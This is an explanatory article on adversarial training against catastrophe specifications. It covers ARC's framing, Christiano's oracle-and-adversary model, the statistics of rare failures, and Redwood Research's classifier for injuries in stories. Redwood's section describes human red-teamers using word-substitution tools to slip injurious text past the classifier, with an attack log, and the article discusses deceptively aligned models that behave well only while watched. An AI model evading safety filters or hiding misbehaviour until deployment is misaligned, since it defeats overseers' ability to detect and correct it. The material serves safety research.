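# Adversarial training against a trusted catastrophe specification

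## Training a model never to violate a catastrophe specification

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model more reliable. Developers search for inputs on which the model fails, train it to do better on them, and repeat. The method is hardest to apply when the developer wants a model that never takes a forbidden action, even in billions of uses. The developer has a rule, called a catastrophe specification, that defines which actions are forbidden. Ordinary training and testing depend on failures that someone has observed, but the failures that matter most here may be too rare to observe before the model is deployed.

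An AI system might take an engineer's description of a project, such as a bridge or a chemical plant, and return a plan. Most bad plans would waste money or time, and a colleague would correct them. A few could kill a great many people, and the developer wants the system never to propose one of those. This example follows *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on aligning AI systems with human interests. In the paper, the feared output is a plan that creates a doomsday device. ARC calls behaviour catastrophic only if it must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth qualifies. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic. The definition allows the system to propose a lethal plan in a laboratory, where nobody will build it, so it harms no one and the developer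 can use it for training.

### The model, the specification and the violation rate

M is the model and x is an input, here the project description. M(x) is the action the model takes, here the plan. The catastrophe specification C is a rule that takes an input and an action and returns 1 if the action must never happen, and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, ARC writes C as a function of the action alone, but allows that judging an action may also require the input. It often will, because the same plan to flood a valley is routine if the valley is empty but would kill many people if a town stands in it.

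A checker applies the rule. It can be a person, another model, or a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories). The checker is "trusted" if the developers believe it is not working against them, though it may still make mistakes.

The deployment distribution D is the mix of inputs that the model will meet in real use, with each kind of input weighted by how often it turns up. The violation rate is the probability that the model does something forbidden on an input drawn from a stated distribution:

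P(C(x, M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D.

A model's violation rate depends on the distribution of inputs it is measured on. The same model can have a much higher rate on questions from people who want to build a weapon than on questions from bridge engineers.

A low violation rate is easy to reach if the model doesn't have to be useful, since a system that answers every request with a blank page never violates C. ARC therefore assumes that developers can find a useful M that never triggers C. It also assumes that C has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, that developers can use C during training, and that running C on every output after training would cost too much. These are working assumptions, and ARC says it does not currently know how to construct a specification that is both this sensitive and this compatible with a useful model.

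### Why not check every action?

A commenter writing on ARC's behalf states the problem under ARC's 2023 post, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*. Given a trusted catastrophe specification C, the goal is a model M for which C(x, M(x)) is very rarely true on the deployment distribution. An alternative is to leave the model unchanged, run the checker on each action before anyone carries it out, and block whatever it flags. The commenter gives two reasons why this may not be enough.

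One is that the checker may be a weaker, trusted model that can recognise a catastrophe given enough time but is too expensive to run continuously on the stronger model's plans. If it needs an hour of computing per plan, checking a hundred thousand plans during training takes about eleven machine-years, which a large developer could afford, but checking a billion plans in use takes more than 110,000 machine-years.

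The other reason, which would hold even if the checker were instant and free, is that blocking an action helps only when there is something safe to do instead. The commenter points to settings in which pausing could itself be catastrophic, and ARC makes the same point about filtering outputs when no safe fall-back action exists. For example, if a model is landing an aircraft and a checker vetoes its last command a few metres above the runway, nothing is controlling the aircraft. In such settings, the model itself must not produce the forbidden action. The commenter also considers it plausible that developers will be able to detect bad behaviour and still suffer a "treacherous turn", in which a model that has behaved well turns on them.

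The importance of the second reason depends on how the model is used. An engineering plan can usually wait a day while a human reads it, so the argument for training the assistant rests mostly on the cost of checking, and a cheaper checker would weaken it. A model that controls something in motion can't wait for a human to review its actions, so the argument for training it would remain however cheap the checker became.

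### Low stakes and high stakes

Some failures don't call for this kind of assurance. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who led ARC's theory team, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We then care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the inputs change, the model may do badly until developers retrain it on the new inputs, but the total harm in that time is small.

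Christiano also states this formally. The model makes T decisions in a row, and ρ is the most harm any one of them can do. The retraining delay, k, is counted in decisions, so developers can train on everything up to decision t before the model makes decision t + k. The low-stakes goal is for the model's total result to fall short of an aligned model's by at most O(ρk√T), meaning a constant times ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision, roughly ρk/√T, shrinks towards zero as the model makes more decisions. Mathematicians can prove a bound of this form when the training loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no local minimum above the lowest point). Neural networks do not have convex losses, and Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect something similar for them.

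The bound is of little use unless ρk, the damage a model can do before retraining corrects it, is small compared with everything at stake. It is small for a badly drawn beam that takes a day to redo. For a plan that kills the population of a city, ρ alone is intolerable, even if the average over a billion plans is good. This is the high-stakes setting, in which a single bad action does unacceptable harm. Retraining afterwards is too late, so developers have to remove the failure before the model receives the input that triggers it.

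Christiano splits the alignment problem roughly into low stakes and "handling catastrophes", and adds that he does not quite know how to formulate the second part. *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, discusses a similar division into scalable oversight and catastrophe minimization. The specification C is one way to make the catastrophe half precise, but it applies to only one action at a time. Christiano describes a world so full of safeguards that any big change must happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if humans understood none of the pieces, and a model could contribute to that damage without ever violating C.

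### The adversarial training loop

The standard tool for the high-stakes half is a loop of search, check and train. A red team of people, models or both looks for inputs on which it expects M to do something forbidden. M produces an action on each input, and the checker applies C. Wherever the result is 1, the developers adjust M's weights to make the forbidden action less likely on that input. The red team then searches for failures in the changed model. The AXRP episode discusses how to do this well when no computer program can determine what counts as a failure, which is the usual situation. For example, a few lines of code can't determine whether a plan would kill people.

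The loop ends when the red team finds no failures. This may mean that none are left or that the red team could not find them, and ARC describes several ways the red team could miss failures. Users may encounter inputs that the red team never considered. They may also search for failures with more resources than the red team had; users often jailbreak AI systems (get around their safeguards) shortly after release. And a capable model with harmful aims might behave well whenever it suspects that it is in training. ARC calls such a model deceptively aligned.

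### The arithmetic of one in a million

Testing and training both fail when violations are rare, even if users are honest and the model hides nothing. Suppose the assistant violates the specification on one in a million inputs from the deployment distribution, and the developers can run only ten thousand tests on random inputs from it.

If a model violates the specification with probability p on each test, the chance that n independent tests are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.000001 and n = 10,000, the developers have about a 99% chance of seeing no failures, and they would also see none if the model were perfectly safe.

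If a model passes n tests without a violation, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is about 3/n. This bound is the rate p at which the model would still have a 5% chance of passing all n tests, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, p ≈ 3/n. Ten thousand clean tests therefore support a bound of three in ten thousand, which is three hundred times the true rate in the example. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean tests, and a model whose true rate is exactly one in a million has a 95% chance of at least one violation in that many tests.

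Meanwhile a billion uses of the model bring about a thousand failures. The same sums for other rates look like this:

| True violation rate | Chance that 10,000 random tests show no failure | Clean tests needed for a 95% bound at this rate | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 3 million | 1,000 |
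| 1 in a billion | 99.999% | 3 billion | 1 |
| 1 in a trillion | 99.999999% | 3 trillion | 0.001 |

In *Low Probability Estimation*, a critical post on ARC's research plans, a former ARC researcher uses the same budget and notes that ten thousand runs are too few to tell a failure rate of one in 100,000 from one in a trillion. As the table shows, a clean result is 90% likely at the first rate and almost certain at the second, so seeing one is hardly evidence for either. Over a billion uses, though, a model with the first rate would fail about ten thousand times, while a model with the second would most likely never fail.

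"Never" is even more demanding. If the developer wants a 95% chance of no failures in a billion uses, the violation rate has to be below about one in twenty billion. Establishing that would take nearly sixty billion random tests without a violation, many times the number of uses. These figures hold only if the checker catches every violation. If it misses half of them, the upper bound on the violation rate after n clean tests doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

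### Why training runs out of failures

Random sampling also gives training too few violations to learn from. Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average error on the training examples, so an input that nobody sampled has no direct effect on the weights. If M violates the specification on one input in a million, a training set of 100,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no violations. In that case, M has the same training error as a perfectly safe model that gives the same answers on those inputs, and no gradient pushes M towards the safe model. Training on other inputs may still make M's behaviour on the rare inputs better or worse, but the procedure can't target that behaviour.

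As a rough rule, random sampling can reduce the violation rate to about one over the number of training examples, but below that it is no longer effective. The commenter in *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* treats this rate as the limit that a better method should beat by a wide margin.

Adversarial training is meant to get past the limit by drawing inputs from a red team instead of sampling at random. If one in a thousand of the red team's inputs makes the model fail, ten thousand attempts produce about ten failures to train on. Random sampling would need ten million. But the advantage shrinks as training succeeds, because each round lowers the violation rate on the red team's inputs too. Once that rate has fallen to one in a million, the red team finds failures no more often than random sampling did at the start. ARC suggests treating the red team as a process that generates inputs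 and so has its own violation rate, which can be above zero even if the process has never produced a failure. ARC's current work aims to estimate that rate without finding a failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes this work as combining an analysis of the model's structure with a description of the inputs.

### When the inputs change

The 3/n bound holds only for the distribution from which the tests were drawn. Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in training or testing and those in deployment, can make a rare failure common even if the model doesn't change. Suppose M proposes a lethal plan every time it receives one unusual kind of request, and only then, and that such requests make up one in a million test inputs. After release, a firm connects the assistant to software that sends these requests constantly, until they make up one in a thousand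 inputs. The violation rate is now a thousand times higher, and a billion uses produce a million failures. In a low-stakes setting, the developers would notice, retrain the model and accept the loss.

Some inputs cannot appear in any test because nobody can make them yet. *Low Probability Estimation* cites an old example of Christiano's in which a model behaves well until it is given the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for present computers to factor. The red team cannot produce those factors, but the model could easily recognise them by multiplying them together. Every copy of the model may receive the factors on the day somebody publishes them.

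A dangerous model can pass training even without a shift. ARC observes that a model typically spends more time in use than in training, so it could have a small, constant probability of acting catastrophically and never do so in training. If that probability were one in a hundred million, there would be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in ten million training runs, but roughly ten catastrophes would be expected in a billion uses.

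### Who checks, who searches, and where the result holds

A claim that adversarial training has made a model safe depends on who or what checked for violations. Human checkers, a weaker model and an automatic classifier miss different things, and a violation that the checker misses is recorded as a passed test. During training, a missed violation also means that developers leave in place, or even reward, the behaviour they meant to remove.

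Even a perfect checker can't catch failures on inputs that nobody submits to it, so the search for inputs matters separately from the checker's accuracy. A handful of red teamers working for a week will stop finding failures long before a large population of users does. If a red team reports that it found nothing, the significance of that result depends on how much it tried, what tools it used, and whether it could have produced the inputs that the developers fear.

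The result holds only for a particular distribution of inputs. Developers care about the inputs a model will meet in deployment, but they have to measure on a distribution they can sample or at least describe. They can broaden this distribution by adding noise to the training inputs. In the limit, this gives every possible input some weight, so the distribution includes any catastrophic input. ARC points out that the catastrophic inputs in such a broad distribution may be highly unrealistic, and may make up only a small fraction of those a model would meet in practice. It still thinks that lowering the catastrophe rate on random inputs might make a model safer in use, though the rate does not measure how much safer.

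## Christiano's 2016 model: a catastrophe oracle and a red team

Christiano generalized the loop of search, check and train in *Learning with catastrophes*, a post he wrote in May 2016 and republished on the forum LessWrong in 2019. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. ARC's later definition would exclude that accident, but the model works the same way whichever definition the developer uses.

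### Episodes, transcripts and the checker

The agent, which is the model M from the previous section, acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. For the engineering assistant, an episode is one request and one plan, so the transcript is just x and M(x). A self-driving car's transcript might contain thousands of camera frames and steering commands, and what the car does early in the drive affects what it sees later.

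The checker, which Christiano calls an oracle, decides whether a transcript is catastrophic. It could be a quality-assurance analyst who reads transcripts. During training, developers can show it any sequence of observations and actions, including ones they have made up, so training can begin before the agent interacts with the real world. Once the agent is acting, it can't consult the checker, because there is no time to review each action.

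A single catastrophic transcript from a real episode counts as immediate failure. Christiano judges a learning method by its probability of such a failure and by the total reward it earns if none occurs. The agent only needs to do as well as the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) that never makes a catastrophic decision.

This is the online version, in which the agent learns while it works and every episode counts. In the batch version, the agent first trains on many episodes and is judged only on its reward and catastrophe probability at test time. The batch version is closer to the engineering assistant, whose developers can let it propose lethal plans in a laboratory. A car learning on public roads is an example of the online version.

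Christiano brings in a checker because ordinary machine learning typically can't avoid catastrophes reliably without strong statistical assumptions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) later proved a supporting result in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their agent faces T inputs in a row and may ask a mentor what to do. If the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than T, its worst-case chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1 as T grows, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

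The proof divides the inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others. With a million inputs, 10,000 sections and 100 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 99% of the sections and is wrong in about half of them. In the highest-risk version of the construction, each wrong guess has on average a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. After about half a million wrong guesses, the agent has roughly a four in a million chance of having avoided catastrophe.

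Plaut and colleagues also give conditions under which the agent can succeed. The mentor's policy has to come from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and an action that is safe for one input has to be nearly as safe for similar inputs. The agent then asks for help whenever an input is unfamiliar, and both its extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking fall towards zero. But this agent needs a mentor who can answer when it is about to act. Christiano's agent has nobody to ask then, so it has to learn everything beforehand from questions about invented cases.

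### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

Christiano says that the checker should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if it meets two conditions:

1. The agent's decision was itself disastrously wrong.
2. What the agent observed was plausible enough that developers could fairly expect it to cope.

The second condition is needed because developers can invent the observations. Without it, someone looking for failures could feed the car camera images in which houses vanish between frames, or a speedometer reading that contradicts all its other inputs. The agent would then train on situations that could never occur on a road, and perhaps no policy could handle all of them. The condition also carries a risk, because a checker that rejects anything unfamiliar as implausible would discount the failures that a distribution shift causes.

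Christiano assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah calls this assumption somewhat strong. Suppose the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, and the checker judges only outcomes. If the checker marks as catastrophic every transcript that ends with news of a deadly bridge collapse, an environment that always ends with that news makes every policy fail, including one that refuses to design bridges. For the assumption to hold, either the environment must have limits or the checker must judge the agent's decisions as well as the outcomes.

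Another commenter, rmoehn, answered that the post already covers this, because the checker receives actions as well as observations and the first condition concerns a decision. Shah replied that the method then avoids only catastrophes that the agent could have foreseen, while the post suggests that it avoids all of them. But rmoehn thought some limit like this was necessary, since an agent responsible for every catastrophe would put much of its effort into predicting and preventing disasters and neglect its task. They eventually agreed that the checker has to decide when an agent is accountable, and that the post should have said so.

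Shah's point narrows what success would mean. If the assistant designs a sound bridge and an unforeseeable earthquake destroys it, killing people, the violation rate stays at zero. Shah's point also makes the checker's job harder, because judging the decision requires knowing what a competent engineer would have noticed in the plans, whereas a collapsed bridge is easy to recognise. Christiano expects human judges to miss powerful systems' catastrophic actions when those actions look inoffensive, and he proposes using a team of humans and AI to check them.

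Shah also asked whether developers need to train against catastrophes directly. He argued that even a fairly weak agent would know enough to avoid catastrophic behaviour in practice if it were corrigible, meaning roughly that it helped its overseers stay in control and correct it. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that without worst-case training, an agent might look corrigible on the training distribution but turn harmful after deployment. Shah accepted this.

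### Searching every environment

If developers could question the checker without limit, the problem would be straightforward. They could take any competent learning algorithm and do the following before each episode:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and show each transcript to the checker.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
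3. If none is, begin the real episode.

Ordinary rewards never fall below 0, so a reward of −1 makes a catastrophe worse than any safe result. When the search finds no catastrophe, the agent already acts safely in every environment it could meet.

The process ends because the agent learns from each catastrophic transcript, and a competent learner makes a limited number of mistakes before it learns a safe policy. Christiano puts the limit on step 2 at the time needed to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. This limit can be low. Suppose there are two possible actions and a million candidate policies, at least one of which is never catastrophic, and the agent always does what most of the remaining candidates would do. Whenever its action is catastrophic, at least half of the remaining candidates would have made the same mistake, and the developers can discard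 them. The agent can cause at most 19 catastrophes, because a twentieth would leave no candidates, and the safe policy is never discarded.

So the training itself can take little compute, and almost all the work is in step 1. If an input has 100 features, each either present or absent, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years, and each further feature doubles the time. A drive with 100 moments at which a pedestrian either steps out in front of the car or doesn't has the same number of possible cases.

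Random search can find a failure after testing only a small fraction of the possible inputs, as long as the failure doesn't require too many features to take particular values. If the agent fails whenever 20 particular features take particular values, it fails on about one input in a million, and a billion random tries would find nearly a thousand failures. If the failure requires particular values for all 100 features, a billion tries have less than one chance in 10²⁰ of finding it.

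### The agent against the adversary

Christiano's practical substitute for step 1 is a second model, the adversary, which plays the environment. The adversary and the agent take turns, with the adversary choosing what the agent observes and the agent choosing what to do. The adversary wins if the checker marks the resulting transcript as catastrophic.

When the adversary wins, the transcript goes into the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and into the adversary's with a reward of +1, and the count of consecutive losses resets to zero. When the adversary loses, it gets −1 and the count goes up by one. Once the adversary has lost N games in a row, where N is a number the developers choose, the agent plays a real episode. The hope is that if the adversary can't bring about a catastrophe, the real environment can't either.

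That hope is unproven. The real environment isn't adversarial, which helps the developers, but the adversary, like any red team, may overlook situations that arise there. A run of N losses by the adversary is also weaker evidence than N ordinary clean tests, because the developers keep playing until they get such a run, and with enough attempts they will get one by chance. Christiano says the approach has serious problems and doesn't think it can work on its own, though he expects it to combine well with other techniques. He discusses the idea at greater length in a separate post on red teams.

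Another difficulty is that once the agent has become fairly safe, the adversary loses nearly every game and receives −1 each time, no matter how close it came. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found a way around this in two simulated tasks at DeepMind. In one, an agent drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, and in the other, an agent controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. The adversary chose only the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the position of the joints.

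Because the finished agents rarely failed, the researchers trained a network to predict failures from data on earlier versions of the same agents, which had failed much more often. The adversary then drew a batch of random starting conditions and tried the one with the highest predicted risk. For the median humanoid agent, random testing needed about 110,000 episodes to find a fall, and the adversary needed 33. Replaying the starting conditions that had caused falls in training took a median of about 10,000 episodes. On the driving task, random testing needed a median of 1,000 episodes to find a failure, and the adversary needed 5.

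These results show that a learned adversary can beat random testing by a factor of thousands, but the gains depend on the finished agent failing in much the same ways as its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not enough when the failures look nothing alike. An agent that behaved well throughout training and failed only on a rare signal would give the predictor no failures to learn from. The experiments also measured only the search, without training the agents on the failures it found. In addition, a simulator can detect a fall automatically, whereas Christiano's checker has to make hard judgements.

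### Other routes to a worst-case guarantee

In February 2018, Christiano surveyed techniques that might keep a model from ever failing too badly. His goal by then was less demanding than that of the 2016 model. He distinguished benign failures, in which a system performs poorly on something new, from malign ones, in which it still acts competently but towards a goal nobody intended. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate every benign failure, and concentrated on the malign ones. A catastrophe specification does not distinguish between the two, since a benign failure can kill as many people as a malign one.

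He also explained why a red team is likely to miss some failures however hard it works. Suppose finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching then finds about 24 failures, and searching a thousand times as long finds only ten more. He mostly suggested ways to make the adversary's job easier. It could use tools that show what the model is computing, or alter some of those computations directly. Developers could also count the adversary as successful when the model's internal reasoning looks as if it would lead to catastrophe in other circumstances, an idea that later became relaxed adversarial training. An adversary with too much control over the model's internals could trivially make any model fail, so developers would have to limit it to failures that could arise naturally.

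Transparency, or looking inside the model to see how it chooses its actions, might also reveal a malign failure before it happens. Christiano argues that training gives a model only the capabilities it uses on the training data, so the machinery that would produce a competent malign act should already be active on that data and open to inspection. Training against whatever the inspection finds is risky, because many rounds of it may remove the failures that people can understand and leave those they can't. He advises developers who have any doubts about their methods to treat even one such discovery as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

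Formal verification would replace the search with a mathematical proof that no input makes the model misbehave. A proof can cover a huge number of cases at once. For example, one can prove that 100 features, each worth 0 or 1, never add up to more than 100 without listing all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. If such a proof were available for the assistant, it would rule out even very rare failures and would still hold if the inputs changed after release.

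Christiano sees at least two problems with verification. One is that proving anything about a model large enough to be interesting is extremely hard. He has some hope of overcoming this, because developers could train the model to be easier to verify and could choose a property that it satisfies by a wide margin.

The other problem is specifying what to prove. A proof needs an exact statement of what the model must never do. "This plan would kill people" is not exact enough, and a human checker's judgment doesn't provide such a statement either. Developers could train a model to imitate the checker and use the imitation as the specification. The imitation could be very slow, since nobody would need to run it after deployment, and verification would transfer its reliability to a fast model. But the proof would show only that the fast model never does what the imitation would call catastrophic,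 so it would not rule out catastrophes the imitation fails to recognize. Christiano also considers building up trusted models of the overseer in stages and doing without an explicit specification, but finds none of the three approaches satisfactory on its own.

Verification may take too many queries even with a good specification. A commenter on the survey pointed out that most verification methods assume unlimited fast access to the specification, and guessed that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more queries than training the model. The reply was that this need not hold if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the task itself is hard enough to use nearly all of the model's capacity. The commenter agreed that the number of queries was therefore not a clear obstacle.

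## Redwood Research's attempt to train out injuries in stories

Christiano proposed a project to test whether the loop of search, check and train in his 2016 model could make a real system almost never fail when only people can recognise a failure. Redwood Research, a new non-profit alignment lab, took it on as the first full test of the idea on language models. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes the project. Other researchers had used human attackers to make an offensive-speech classifier more robust, but Redwood wanted a failure rate far lower than machine-learning researchers usually study. Surge AI, which supplied many of the human labels, put the target at 99.999% reliability.

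### Injury as a stand-in for catastrophe

The system reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A "catastrophe" is a fourth sentence in which a character gets hurt. Redwood chose injuries arbitrarily, but it wanted a rule simple enough for a large team of non-experts to apply and for small models to learn, so its researchers could focus on making failures rare.

The input x is the three-sentence prompt, and M(x) is the new sentence, or completion. C equals 1 if, on the most natural reading, the completion introduces a new injury to a person or animal, or reveals that an injury in the prompt was worse than it seemed. The injury must be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and must have begun by the end of the completion. Illness and death count as injuries.

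Human contractors served as the checker, labelling each "snippet" (a prompt and its completion) as injurious, not injurious or unsure. The researchers treated "unsure" as injurious in training to make the system cautious.

Ziegler gave a practical reason on AXRP for using people rather than a program as the checker. Researchers might be tempted to consult a program far more often than would be practical for a developer worried about real catastrophes.

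### Training the classifier instead of the generator

The system uses two models, a generator and a classifier. The generator writes the completions. It is GPT-Neo-2.7B, a language model that the researchers trained further on fan fiction and then left unchanged. The classifier is DeBERTa V3, a much smaller model with 304 million parameters. It gives each snippet a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that an injury is more likely. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system discards the completion and generates another. After 100 rejections, it returns an empty completion.

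Redwood used adversarial training only on the classifier, so the generator proposed injuries as often at the end of the project as at the beginning. Redwood had planned to train the generator as well, but decided that this would mainly save computing time.

The experiment differs from the problem as ARC poses it, in which the model itself must never take the forbidden action. Redwood trained an automated imitation of the human checker and ran it on every output. That is enough for stories, because the system can always write a different sentence or none at all, but it would not be enough for a model landing an aircraft, which can't simply decline to act.

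The researchers accidentally trained the generator mostly on stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy, because they sorted their stories alphabetically before taking the first part of the list. Ziegler acknowledged on AXRP that the test on random prompts may therefore cover only particular kinds of injury. Because the generator kept bringing up Alex Rider, its writing may also have been a low standard for the filtered system to match.

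### How the contractors attacked the classifier

The researchers first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets. Only about 2.4% of random completions involved an injury, so they used rough rules to find more. One rule selected text that had the word "sliced" near a weapon such as a sword and didn't mention food such as bread. The rules raised the share of snippets with injuries in the training set to about 10%.

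People could easily fool the baseline classifier. Contractors typed a prompt and a completion into a web page, watched the score change as they edited, and submitted the snippet if the score fell below 0.05 and they believed that somebody in it was hurt. Other contractors then checked the label. This produced 1,492 snippets. Partway through, the researchers retrained the classifier on the data they had so far, hoping to push the contractors to find new ways to fool it.

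Redwood let the contractors write sentences that the generator would almost never produce, partly because restricting them would have slowed the work. The other reason was theoretical: a future model with harmful aims might look for any sentence its filter missed, however unusual.

Next, the researchers had GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrase the contractors' snippets, and sent human labellers only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted as safe. This added 12,514 snippets, about a fifth of which described injuries. Collecting data this way took little human time because people can judge whether a sentence describes an injury much faster than they can invent one that fools a classifier.

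In the last method, the contractors started with an injurious snippet and used better tools to try to lower its score without removing the injury. The interface highlighted the words most likely to affect the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. The contractors produced 4,904 training snippets this way.

Ziegler and colleagues print a log of one such attack. It began at 3:27 p.m. with a sentence about searching a building for more than a hundred bodies, which scored 0.67. By 3:35 the tool's suggestions had changed a pair of binoculars in the prompt to a rifle and lowered the score to 0.27. Further substitutions lowered it to 0.066, and then a clause the attacker added by hand raised it to 0.11. At 3:49 the text still mentioned a hundred rotting bodies, but it scored 0.0026. The attacker made a few more changes and submitted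 the snippet a minute later with a score of 0.002.

Redwood did not train a second model to play the adversary, as Christiano proposed in 2016. It reasoned that if an adversary built from the same base model could reliably write injuries that the classifier missed, the classifier should have been able to learn to catch them from the same data. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected that people would also label the adversary's attempts, which would add new information. Ziegler agreed that the original argument was a little overstated and that such an adversary could be a good way to explore. He still doubted that it could reliably beat a classifier that started with the same knowledge.

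Published automatic attacks change words until the classifier's answer flips, but the changes may also remove the injury, and only a person could tell whether they had. Ziegler pointed out that if another model could tell, Redwood should have used that model as the classifier.

### The threshold and the quality of the writing

Redwood measured how much filtering conservatively reduced the quality of completions. Contractors compared pairs of completions for the same prompt and picked the better one, with a tie counting as half a win. A score of 50% would mean filtered completions were as good as unfiltered ones.

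The researchers then lowered the threshold as far as they could while staying 95% confident that quality was above 48%. This gave thresholds between about 0.0017 and 0.0021, and the system discarded any completion that scored higher. The filter rejected about 30% of random snippets and between 50% and 60% of the completions proposed while the system was running. The second figure is higher because the system tries repeatedly when a prompt invites violence.

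On 5,000 new prompts, the filtered systems scored between 49.2% and 49.6%, with a margin of about 0.7 points. The system found no acceptable completion in 100 attempts for between 3 and 13 of those prompts, depending on the classifier. Some of these prompts made an injury hard to avoid, such as one that ended with a searing pain shooting through the narrator. Another prompt that failed was a harmless passage about eye colour that mentioned injury as a possible cause of mismatched eyes.

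These scores are averages over all prompts, so a bad result on a few violent scenes hardly affects them. Stories can also continue in many equally good ways, whereas a player of the board game Go has far less freedom. Ziegler agreed with this on AXRP and expected such a strict threshold to reduce quality more on tasks like Go. An engineering assistant might lose little by discarding half its plans for an ordinary footbridge, but it could lose a great deal on a difficult site where only one design works and the classifier rejects it.

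The quality test also looked only one sentence ahead. Ziegler expected that a whole story written through the filter would become rather boring.

### Results on random prompts

To measure the violation rate in ordinary use, the researchers collected 100,033 random snippets from the same kind of stories. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. The labellers found injuries in 2,447 of them.

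The violation rate of the whole system depends on how often the classifier rejects completions, as well as on how many injurious ones it misses. Suppose the classifier accepts only one in twenty completions for a battle scene. The system will draw about twenty completions before accepting one, so the classifier has about twenty chances to let an injury through. The researchers therefore generated 100 further completions for each prompt to estimate the classifier's acceptance rate, and weighted the prompt by the average number of draws needed. The battle scene would get a weight of 20, and a prompt whose completions always pass would get a weight of 1.

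| Classifier | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Estimated violation rate after filtering | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 0.0030% | 0 to 0.0070% |
| With handwritten attacks added | 3 | 0.0049% | 0 to 0.0100% |
| With paraphrases added | 2 | 0.0034% | 0 to 0.0080% |
| With tool-assisted attacks added | 2 | 0.0022% | 0 to 0.0056% |

Each classifier trained on the same number of snippets, with attack data replacing some of the ordinary stories. Replacing about 11% of the training set with this unusual text had no measurable effect. The intervals overlap almost completely, and Ziegler and colleagues think they are probably too narrow. With so few misses, the sample may have lacked a rare, heavily weighted failure that would have raised the estimate substantially.

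The misses were also hard to interpret, because the four classifiers missed only four different snippets between them, and the researchers considered just one of those clearly injurious. In that snippet, a character says "I won't die forgotten" and adds, "Not like Alex." The final classifier caught that snippet but missed one in which a man is told that he had not looked so good the last time, which could mean that he had been hurt or drunk.

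The baseline left little room for improvement. With its strict threshold, it had already reduced the violation rate from 2.4% to about 0.003%, a factor of roughly 800, without any adversarial training. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the system's reliability to the threshold. Even a perfect classifier could not have shown a clear gain on this test, because by the 3/n bound, finding no violations in 100,033 snippets would still be consistent with a violation rate of about 0.003%.

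Showing a tenfold improvement would take about a million labelled snippets without a miss. The team estimated that labelling 30,000 cost about $10,000, so a million would cost more than $300,000. A rate of 0.003% would still produce about 30,000 injuries in a billion uses.

The strict threshold does not fully explain the lack of improvement. The researchers also compared the classifiers at thresholds up to 0.1, where misses are more common, and still saw no meaningful difference on random prompts.

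### Time to find a failure

The researchers also measured how long contractors needed to find a snippet that a classifier wrongly accepted. They divided the total time spent attacking each classifier by the number of successful attacks. Each contractor attacked a randomly assigned classifier each day without knowing which one, so that differences in skill would not favour any classifier.

With the editing tool, the average time rose from 13 minutes for the baseline to 26 minutes for the final classifier. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44.

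On AXRP, Ziegler related the two kinds of test to two ways a deceptively aligned model might escape detection. Tests on random prompts address a model that fails at random but very rarely, while the search times address one that waits for an unmistakable sign that training is over. Nobody can sample such signs at random, so the researchers instead asked how hard it would be for someone to deliberately get an injury past the filter.

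Doubling the time it takes to find a failure slows attacks but does not stop them. Ten contractors working an eight-hour day would find about 370 failures in the baseline and about 185 in the final classifier. For a filter that must never fail, the time would have to grow until a determined attacker could not find even one failure. One reader of Redwood's first announcement had hoped for a gain of many orders of magnitude and suspected that the first doubling was the easiest. The team replied that it had made more progress on attack than on defence.

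The training generalised beyond the snippets the classifier had seen. The final classifier caught most of the new attacks that contractors had aimed at earlier classifiers. Attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that the training had created few new weaknesses.

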